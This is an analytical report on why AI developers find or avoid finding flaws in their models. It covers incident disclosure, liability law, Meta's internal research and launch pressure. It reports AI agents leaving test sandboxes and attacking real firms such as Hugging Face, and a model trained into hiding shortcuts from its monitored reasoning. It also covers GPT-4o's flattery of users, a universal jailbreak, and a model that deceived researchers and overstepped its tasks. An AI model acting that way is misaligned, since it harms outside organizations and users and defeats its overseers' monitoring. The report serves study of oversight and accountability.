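Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13 and that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on July 19, and on July 20 the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

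OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on July 21 and said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is consistent with the later timeline, but readers could easily have thought that OpenAI noticed the breach at about the same time as its victim. OpenAI had received warnings well before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in May. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In these cases the monitoring worked, but the people who saw the signals did not recognize how serious they were. OpenAI has since conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

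Anthropic found its incidents only by reviewing its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to check 141,006 earlier test runs. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by July 24. The earliest dated from April. By the time of its statement, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organizations concerned, and neither had noticed anything.

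The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, and finding it took two days. The company had the records and the skill to search them, but no reason to think the search was worthwhile. Anthropic says that it and Irregular, which ran the test environment, both believed the environment had no internet access. It also says that they could have read the transcripts more thoroughly and watched the tests as they ran. This looks like neglect, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone avoided the transcripts for fear of what they contained, although outsiders cannot check this.

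Outside testers discovered other cases. According to a second statement from OpenAI (2026), security monitoring at the UK government's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after a test began. The institute contained the activity within about an hour. It later identified 19 events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during the institute's tests. On July 29, Irregular notified OpenAI of a separate incident. Two days earlier, Anthropic had formally notified Irregular of three incidents of its own. The timing suggests that one discovery led to the other, but OpenAI does not say so.

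Meta's case became public through the press. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* relied on people familiar with the matter. The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* reports that Meta confirmed the incident later the same day and attributed it to an error by Irregular. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague. It is unknown whether Meta would have disclosed the incident without the press report.

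In all four cases with a documented discovery, the developer's own monitoring failed to catch the breach as it happened. This doesn't show how well such monitoring works in general. If a developer notices an agent's first attempt to leave a test environment and stops it, there is no breach to report, so a list of breaches consists mostly of cases that live monitoring missed.

### Why developers publish bad news about themselves

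Some developers have published unflattering findings that outsiders were unlikely to discover. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The error had taught the model to hide part of what it was doing. Google used the episode to argue for its policy of not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

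In an unusual exchange in August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published the results of safety tests they had run on the other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than it had expected. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. This kind of exchange reduces the advantage a company has when its rival's flaws are published and its own models go unexamined, because both companies' flaws become public and neither can soften the other's tests in advance. But the exchange covered only models already on the market, so neither company risked a delayed launch.

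The most obvious reason to look for flaws is that they are easier to fix early. Anthropic, for example, could correct its test environments before it put stronger models in them. But this doesn't explain why a company would publish the flaws it finds, since it could make the same repairs without telling anyone.

One reason to publish despite the embarrassment is that the news may come out anyway. Hugging Face had already published its side and was investigating. Anthropic had to warn three organizations, any of which could have spoken to a reporter, and Irregular worked for several developers at once. A company that publishes first can also choose how to describe what happened. Anthropic praised OpenAI for its report, then listed how its own incidents differed. It said, among other things, that it had found them in a review it started itself and that its newest model had stopped once it recognized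 that a target was real.

As in the theory of disclosure, a company's silence can also count against it once its competitors have published. After OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, and Anthropic had urged other developers to carry out similar reviews, a developer that reported nothing could expect to be asked whether it had looked. Missing documents have a similar effect. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes complaints about the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a thin one for Meta's Llama 4. But critics knew to expect those reports, and nobody outside a company would notice that the long sessions in Vietnamese were missing.

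Candor may also help a developer hire safety researchers, who often care about how an employer handles bad results, and be taken seriously when it comments on new laws. Both effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them.

### Whether disclosure was rewarded

The companies did receive some praise. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a comment that OpenAI included in its own statement. Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) told Meta that the senator appreciated its decision to share preliminary findings, then discussed the risks of using unreleased models internally. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, credited OpenAI and Anthropic for coming forward, then cited the incidents as a reason for Congress to pass a bill to license independent verifiers. Freedman runs an organization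 that promotes the idea.

OpenAI faced political and legal consequences. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's first statement, and named the incident as an example. In August, according to Axios, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. Anthropic disclosed its incidents voluntarily, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, introduced them as the second such disclosure by a major AI company that month. A reader skimming the headlines would have seen little difference between Anthropic, which had searched its own files, and OpenAI, whose victim had raised the alarm.

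Most of these consequences probably came from the incidents rather than from disclosing them. Hugging Face had already gone public with the incident, so OpenAI would have faced lawmakers and attorneys general even if it had said as little as possible, and they might have shown it less goodwill. Anthropic's case is a better test of how much disclosure hurts a company, because two of the organizations it warned had noticed nothing. But knowing whether disclosure left Anthropic better off would require comparing it with a company that found the same thing and kept quiet, and such a company would not appear in the news.

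Freedman and Hadfield write that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. That claim is too strong for the Hugging Face breach, which the victim detected and published, and for the problems the UK institute found in its own tests. It fits Anthropic's three incidents much better, which are also the cases where a developer most clearly had a choice about whether to look.

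OpenAI's disclosure may have mainly benefited other companies and their potential victims, and OpenAI gains little from those benefits. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its files, and Anthropic's findings gave Irregular a reason to examine its work for other clients.

OpenAI also remained selective about what it published. As Forlini points out, its 37-page technical report of August 26 left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. The company had asked its outside investigators to examine only the week of July 7 to 13. The report did include the missed warnings from May and June. Publishing them the same week the Alabama subpoena arrived gave state lawyers a list of events to ask about.

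## Liability and test results as evidence in court

In US civil cases, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents before trial and can question its employees under oath. Someone suing an AI developer can therefore obtain unpublished emails, chat messages, draft reports and test results. If a safety researcher types "this will hurt someone" to a colleague, a jury may hear that message years later. Company lawyers thus have a reason to care about which tests staff run and how they describe the results.

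### How knowledge enters a lawsuit

Many US lawsuits over injuries allege negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A company is normally negligent only if it could have foreseen the kind of harm that happened, so a test that revealed the danger helps the victim's case. The same test can create a duty to warn, because a manufacturer has to tell users about serious risks it knows or should know about.

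Knowledge matters even more for punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct and come on top of compensation. Carelessness alone does not justify them. In California, the victim must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have acted this way or approved of it. Senior staff thus have a legal reason to prefer not to hear bad news. In the payroll case, a tester's ticket would show that the developer could have foreseen the leak, but punitive damages would be harder to win if no executive had read it.

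Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company can use its test records to show that it took reasonable care. But he adds that the same records can help plaintiffs prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, both of which are otherwise hard to prove. He concludes that fear of lawsuits can add to the market pressures that already discourage developers from investigating their models.

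### When ignorance protects a company

Several rules are meant to stop a company from escaping liability by not looking for defects. Courts hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must keep up with the science and test its product. The American Law Institute's influential summary of product law treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

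A second rule treats willful blindness as knowledge. The US Supreme Court defined willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a company copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that someone is willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. This covers a manager who suspects a particular flaw and cancels the test that would reveal it, but not one who has no particular suspicion and just prefers a short list of tests.

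Even where a company should have tested, the victim may be unable to prove what the test would have found. According to Ramakrishnan, fellow legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this will often defeat claims against AI developers. A victim would have to show that more testing would have prevented the injury, for example by leading the developer to hold the model back. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a breast implant case, a California appeals court refused to recognize a separate duty to run long-term tests when nobody knew what they would have found.

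Ramakrishnan expects most courts to be more flexible. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. He adds that judges tend to demand less proof of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. This helps a victim who can show that a developer skipped an obvious test, but it helps less when few people would have thought of the missing test.

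Suppose that the accountant in the payroll case publishes the salaries and an employee sues the developer. Leaving aside whether the law compensates this kind of injury, the employee's chances would depend heavily on what the developer knew:

| What the developer did | Negligence claim | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw and tried to repair it before release | Weak, because the test is evidence of care | Very unlikely |
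| Found the flaw and released the model anyway | Strong | Possible, especially if an executive knew |
| Suspected the flaw and canceled the test | Strong if the employee can prove the suspicion | Possible, but hard to prove |
| Never thought of the test | Depends on what a careful developer would have tested | Unlikely |

A developer that releases a model without fixing a flaw is in the best legal position if it never thought of the test that would have revealed the flaw. For example, it can argue that nobody in the industry tested long sessions in Vietnamese, at least until a competitor publishes such a test. A developer that finds the flaw and fixes it is in an even better position. The law therefore encourages developers to test when they expect to be able to fix what they find, and may discourage testing when they expect to find a danger they can't afford to remove.

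### Meta's research on its own users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had to defend itself in court against its own research. In *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, Vanian (2026) writes for CNBC that the company hired social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its network affected users, partly to show that it took the risks seriously.

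In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the authorities and *The Wall Street Journal*. According to one presentation, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure referred to girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of the 12 issues in the study, struggling girls found Instagram helpful more often than harmful. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that state attorneys general began investigating after the newspaper's reports and sued in 2023.

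Later lawsuits brought out more documents. In November 2025, Reuters described a court filing about Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta had people stop using Facebook for a week. Participants reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs say Meta buried the result, while Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. A flawed method is a good reason to end a study, but a company that wanted to know the answer could also have designed a better study.

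Some former employees say that Meta restricted research after the Haugen leak. In September 2025, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had interfered with studies of the dangers children face in virtual reality. *The Washington Post* reported that internal documents included legal advice to conduct sensitive studies under legal privilege, which can keep documents from the other side in a lawsuit, and to describe findings in vaguer terms. Meta called this a false narrative based on selected documents and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. That number is hard to interpret without knowing which studies the lawyers rejected and which questions they removed from the others.

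Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, gave similar testimony to a Tennessee jury in July 2026, saying that one of Meta's largest internal studies had documented widespread harmful experiences among young Instagram users. *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports his claim that Meta kept the key findings even from its own employees. If so, many of the people who could have used the research never saw it. The case ended in a settlement, so the jury never ruled on his account (CVN, *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al*, 2026).

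### The verdicts of March 2026

Two juries decided against Meta within two days. The New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. Jurors found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and that it hid what it had learned about their sexual exploitation on its services, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026).

The next day in Los Angeles, a jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports that the jurors found, by ten votes to two, that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. The woman's lawyers said that evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury. Half of the award was punitive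 damages. *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, a statement from her lawyers at The Lanier Law Firm, says the jury found malice, oppression and fraud and held Meta 70 percent responsible. Meta's share was $4.2 million and that of Google, which owns YouTube, was $1.8 million, according to RTÉ (2026).

Meta denies the allegations. It says that teen mental health is too complex to link to a single app and that it is confident in its record of protecting teenagers. In early June, the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that YouTube also planned to appeal and that Meta intended to challenge the New Mexico verdict. In August, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, mostly for treatment services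 for young people.

Meta could win an appeal without any ruling on how juries may use a company's internal research. US law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the woman's lawyers targeted features such as endless scrolling instead. The defendants objected repeatedly during the trial that questions were straying into content, and a higher court might agree with them.

The two awards are small for a company with revenue of $201 billion in 2025, but Meta then agreed, on August 26, to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) gives a higher total for the company's recent penalties. But $25 billion of that appears to come from a separate case, in which a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about privacy (*Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it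 misled consumers*, Global News, 2026), so that sum should not be counted as a cost of having studied teenagers.

### What AI companies may learn from Meta

Vanian writes that the verdicts show how researchers' work can become a liability for their employer, and he warns in his headline of trouble for AI research. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, which summarizes his report, says companies may become less willing to examine harm to users if courts treat internal studies this way.

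Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. Meta did the research, the findings leaked, the states investigated and sued, and juries heard what the company had known. Former employees have also testified that Meta then restricted its research, though Meta disputes this. The claim that AI companies will study harm less because of the verdicts is a prediction, and nobody has yet documented a case.

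Two days before Vanian's report, Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) quoted the opposite prediction, that companies will reassess their platforms and make sure they understand them. Both predictions could be right about the same company. It might spend more on age checks, which look good in court, and less on open-ended studies of how its product affects people.

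According to the former employees, Meta imposed the restrictions after the 2021 leak, more than four years before either verdict. Embarrassment may therefore have motivated Meta as much as fear of lawsuits did, but the two are hard to separate because the leak led to the lawsuits.

Meta also might not have done much better in court without its research. New Mexico investigators created a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl, which drew sexual images and approaches from adults. Outside researchers supplied further evidence, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026). The center's co-director testified along with Bejar. YouTube had no leak comparable to Haugen's, but the Los Angeles jury still found that it had known of the danger.

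The juries also punished Meta for failing to warn users or concealing what it knew, not just for having the knowledge. A company that studied a harm, told parents about it and changed the product would bring a very different record to court. But an executive deciding whether to approve a study doesn't yet know whether the company will be willing to make the changes the results might call for. If the most profitable feature is likely to turn out to be the harmful one, canceling the study may look safer.

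### Test records in suits against chatbot makers

Lawyers are already using safety testing as evidence against AI developers. Futurism's *Bells Tolling* describes consumer safety and wrongful death suits against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions. In one of the best-known cases, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Raine, a teenager, had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

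The Raine complaint focuses on safety tests that OpenAI allegedly cut short. According to Ramakrishnan, it alleges that chief executive Sam Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, compressing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Altman also allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Several later complaints repeat these allegations, and one adds that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had shortened the tests. The allegations are unproven, but they show that doing less testing did not keep the subject out of court, because the plaintiffs made the alleged cuts part of their case.

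OpenAI also relies on its testing in its answer, where it says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. A developer that had run no such tests could not have made this argument. In every case Ramakrishnan examined, the developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, and none claimed that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. This gives developers a legal reason to run tests, though mainly tests that they expect the model to pass.

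The type of test is also in dispute. The Raine family argues that OpenAI tested the model mostly on single messages, although people use it for long conversations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. Good results on short tests are weak evidence of care if the developer had reason to believe the danger was in long conversations. A developer in the payroll case would have the same problem with its good results for long sessions in English.

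### Legal privilege and unwritten findings

A company can also investigate a problem while trying to keep the results out of court. Communications with a lawyer for legal advice are normally privileged, and another rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. Companies that suffer a data breach often have a lawyer hire the technical investigators, hoping that privilege will cover the investigators' report.

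Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied the effects of this practice in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* by interviewing more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often restrict investigators' direct contact with the client, limit who inside the company may see the conclusions and tell investigators not to recommend security improvements. The lawyers frequently ask for no written report. The company may still learn how the attacker got in, but its security staff may have little in writing to help them prevent the next attack.

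Court decisions help explain this caution. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that Mandiant, a security company, had written about a breach of the bank's systems. Mandiant had already been working for the bank, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. A company that wants to avoid handing over its next report has reason to hire investigators who don't know its systems and to show the report to as few people as possible.

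The interviews are good evidence that lawyers adopt these practices and of their reasons for doing so. They are weaker evidence of how common the practices are, and they can't show how many later breaches a written report would have prevented. Some interviewees also had a financial interest, since forensic companies earn money from writing reports. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting breach investigations whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical facts. Their proposal resembles laws that protect self-testing in other industries.

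AI developers face similar choices when a model escapes a test environment or harms a user. If the developer in the payroll case investigated the leaked salaries through its lawyers, the engineer responsible for session summaries might be told only to "review the Vietnamese issue." He could easily fix one omission and miss the general fault. There is no comparable study of AI companies, so it is unknown how often their investigations work this way.

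### Which liability rules produce information

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would only partly remove the penalty for knowing about a danger. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, so an internal warning should matter less. But punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering would still depend on how badly the company behaved, so evidence that it knew of the danger would remain expensive.

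Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging, because causation is most of what the victim has to prove. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer choosing how to release a model that criminals might use for cyberattacks. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, logs can link it to an attack. If anyone can download the model, that link is much harder to prove. Strict liability may thus reward the riskier form of release. Developers face the same temptation under negligence, but choosing the riskier form without a good reason could itself count as careless.

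This seems to contradict models like Polinsky and Shavell's, in which making a firm pay for harm to third parties gives it a reason to test. The difference is whether victims can prove their case without the firm's help. Suppose a flaw in a released model has already caused $100 million of harm and will cause another $100 million before anyone else notices it. If the developer doesn't investigate, victims can prove the model's role in only 10 percent of the total harm, so the developer pays $20 million. If it investigates, it repairs the flaw and prevents the second $100 million of harm, but its records let victims prove 60 percent of the first, so it pays $60 million. Even if the investigation and repair are free, investigating costs the developer an extra $40 million while sparing others $100 million of harm.

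A developer that finds and repairs a flaw before release avoids liability for it altogether, because there are no past victims to compensate. Strict liability therefore encourages testing before launch more than it encourages companies to investigate harm their products may already have done.

The legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira describe another advantage of negligence over strict liability. Under negligence, victims have to prove fault, so their lawyers investigate a company's safety procedures and internal debates, and what they find can alert the press and regulators. Strict liability gives lawyers less reason to investigate. But these investigations depend on internal records, and they discourage companies from creating them. They work well for past decisions that people wrote down freely, and less well once employees expect lawyers to read their messages.

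Ramakrishnan proposes shifting some of the burden of proof. If a model behaves in a way that would be a serious crime in a person, or encourages a user to kill himself, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Having no records might then protect a developer less, since the jury could decide against it anyway, and the developer would want evidence that it had been careful. He concedes that the change might reduce the information that lawsuits uncover, but thinks the loss would be modest because plaintiffs would still look for evidence of bad conduct to win punitive damages, as they have in the suits against OpenAI.

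No liability rule works well if the company cannot pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of a trillion dollars of damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. A negligence rule gives it some reason to be careful, since a jury might excuse a company that chose the safer release. Companies can also go bankrupt over much smaller troubles. By October 2026, Character.AI was in bankruptcy proceedings, and a group of state attorneys general had intervened over its safety practices and its handling of customer data (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, *Tennessee Attorney General Fights to Protect Children and Consumers in Character.AI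 Bankruptcy*, 2026).

Legislatures could go further than courts and penalize developers for failing to look for problems. Ramakrishnan lists several options. One is extra damages for a developer that injures someone and does not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. In the example above, investigating would become the cheaper choice only if a developer that didn't investigate had to pay more than three times the normal damages. Another option is to make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had employed no independent investigators. A third is to penalize a developer for lacking a precaution that a comparable developer used, which would give companies a reason to read each other's system cards.

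Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this would be enough, because the penalty applies only after someone is injured and wins a lawsuit. In 2024, he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI for the time being. He now thinks the law has to require developers to investigate their models before harm occurs and give independent parties the power to check that they do. His reason is that dangerous abilities have since begun to emerge.

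### Duties to test and to report

Legislators have already begun to impose such duties. Ramakrishnan writes that developers face no regulations like those that push makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods to test their products. This claim is too strong for a developer that sells its most capable models in Europe, though it is closer to the truth in the United States.

| Law | Testing | Reporting of incidents | Status |
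|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by red-teaming | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Duties in force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
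| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must have a written safety framework | Within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The European duty to test is the most direct. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 details one way for developers to show compliance. Signatories commit to thorough elicitation of a model's capabilities and to deadlines for a first incident report, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the requirements of the AI Act.

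SB 53 instead requires a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon, and to publish summaries of those assessments when it releases a new model. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't require a minimum set of tests. A developer can therefore limit its obligations by promising little, though publishing a thin framework would be embarrassing. The New York law also relies on written frameworks. Both US laws focus on catastrophes, so neither would help much in the payroll case.

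A duty to report does little to make a developer look for incidents if the deadline starts only when the developer learns of one. Suppose a developer is considering a review of a year of old test runs, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face breach. It expects the review to save $2 million in later repairs, but sees a 30 percent chance of finding something it would have to report, which would cost $10 million in investigations and lost business. The reporting duty therefore adds an expected cost of $3 million, which is more than the review would save. Without the duty, the developer would have carried out the review and perhaps kept the result to itself. The formal model of mandatory disclosure shows the same effect: firms test less when they have to publish what they find.

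A duty to test changes the comparison, because a developer that skips the review risks a fine. If the fine is $20 million, even a 10 percent chance of paying it is enough to make the review worthwhile again. But the regulator must be able to notice a missing review, and a developer may still choose the easiest test that meets the requirement. In Europe, much will depend on whether officials examine what a developer chose to test or only check that it submitted a report.

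Legislators can also write the reporting duty so that ignorance is no excuse. US consumer product rules, for example, treat a company as knowing what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. An AI law could do the same for warnings in a developer's own logs. Such a law would apply more easily to the security alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June 2026 than to a test that nobody thought to run, because the alert left a record that an investigator could find.

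## Launch pressure and findings that would delay a release

A delayed launch costs a developer money immediately, while a lawsuit over a flaw may come years after release, if at all. Everyone who works on the model knows the planned launch date, which limits how long testers can search even when the whole company wants them to find any flaws. The date can also make a thorough search unwelcome, because finding a serious flaw would disrupt the schedule and leaving it undiscovered would not.

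### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The Raine complaint alleges that testing lasted a single week. A July 2024 *Washington Post* report, carried by the Sun Journal, had already described that week of testing and attributed it to a launch date set by the company's leaders. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party.

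A company spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but recognized that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was squeezed and the team would not want to work that way again. The team had rehearsed for weeks and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyze the results. The lack of time for analysis may have mattered more than the length of the tests, since an odd result is of little use if nobody has time to interpret it.

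These accounts are consistent with OpenAI's statement that more than 100 outside red-teamers had several months to test GPT-4o. The red-teamers tested successive versions, while the preparedness team was waiting for the model that OpenAI meant to release.

The team had also agreed with company leaders in April that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the economic model above, this lowers D, the cost to the firm when a test finds harm. A bad result would have meant launching a somewhat worse product on the same day, so testers had less reason to fear finding one.

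### From months to days

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time again. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary, says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who said staff and outside groups got just days for evaluations. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) adds that the company used to allow months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testing took six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but now sometimes gets less than a week. Many outlets carried the story, but they all relied on the same report and its anonymous sources.

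The *Financial Times* also quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If testers had an even chance of finding a particular flaw in any given month, they would have a 98 percent chance of finding it within six months, but only about a 15 percent chance within one week.

OpenAI answered that testing had become more efficient. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, told the newspaper that automated tests had allowed a good balance between speed and thoroughness. His argument deserves some weight, because if automation made testers ten times faster, a week of work would find the flaw in the example about 80 percent of the time. But automation mostly speeds up tests that someone has already designed. If GPT-4's testers needed their two months to think of the right question, a faster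 computer would have saved them little time.

A former technical employee raised a different objection, that OpenAI was testing "checkpoints," versions of a model that it then kept developing. The company said that these were nearly identical to the models it released. Testing a checkpoint lets evaluators start earlier, which helps when time is short, but a later change can introduce a flaw. In the payroll case, an engineer might adjust, in the last week before launch, how the model summarizes long sessions. A clean result from the month before would then give no information about the prohibitions the model drops.

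### A release that testers found slightly off

Two weeks after that report, on April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the flaw reached users.

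OpenAI scored the update on fixed sets of questions, ran safety tests, asked experienced staff to talk to it and tried it on a small number of users. The scores generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. Some of the experienced staff said the model "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the good results and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call."

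OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems, but the release process contained no test for it. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and then judged it partly by whether users in a trial liked it. The trial was a poor substitute for a sycophancy test because a flattering model would do well on both measures.

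The account doesn't mention a deadline, and OpenAI may have misjudged the evidence. But release was evidently the default, and an objection without numbers to support it wasn't enough to change that. A tester who says that something feels wrong usually needs time to find out what, so this kind of finding is most likely to be set aside when the next step is a launch.

### Reports from 2026

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available in April 2026, before a government tester could confirm that its final safeguards worked. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique for getting around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had found the final configuration blocked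 every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. The institute was unable to test that configuration properly, though Transformer does not blame the launch date for this. As a result, the repair received less outside checking than the safeguards it replaced.

In October 2026, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. He argued in an essay in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson saw more launches from the inside than most critics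 have, but his complaint about the general pace is hard to check against any particular launch.

Only days earlier, OpenAI had reportedly cancelled a launch because of what its own tests found. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped a model it expected to release in October (as cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it. *The New York Times* also reported that the model had failed to meet OpenAI's safety standards (as cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

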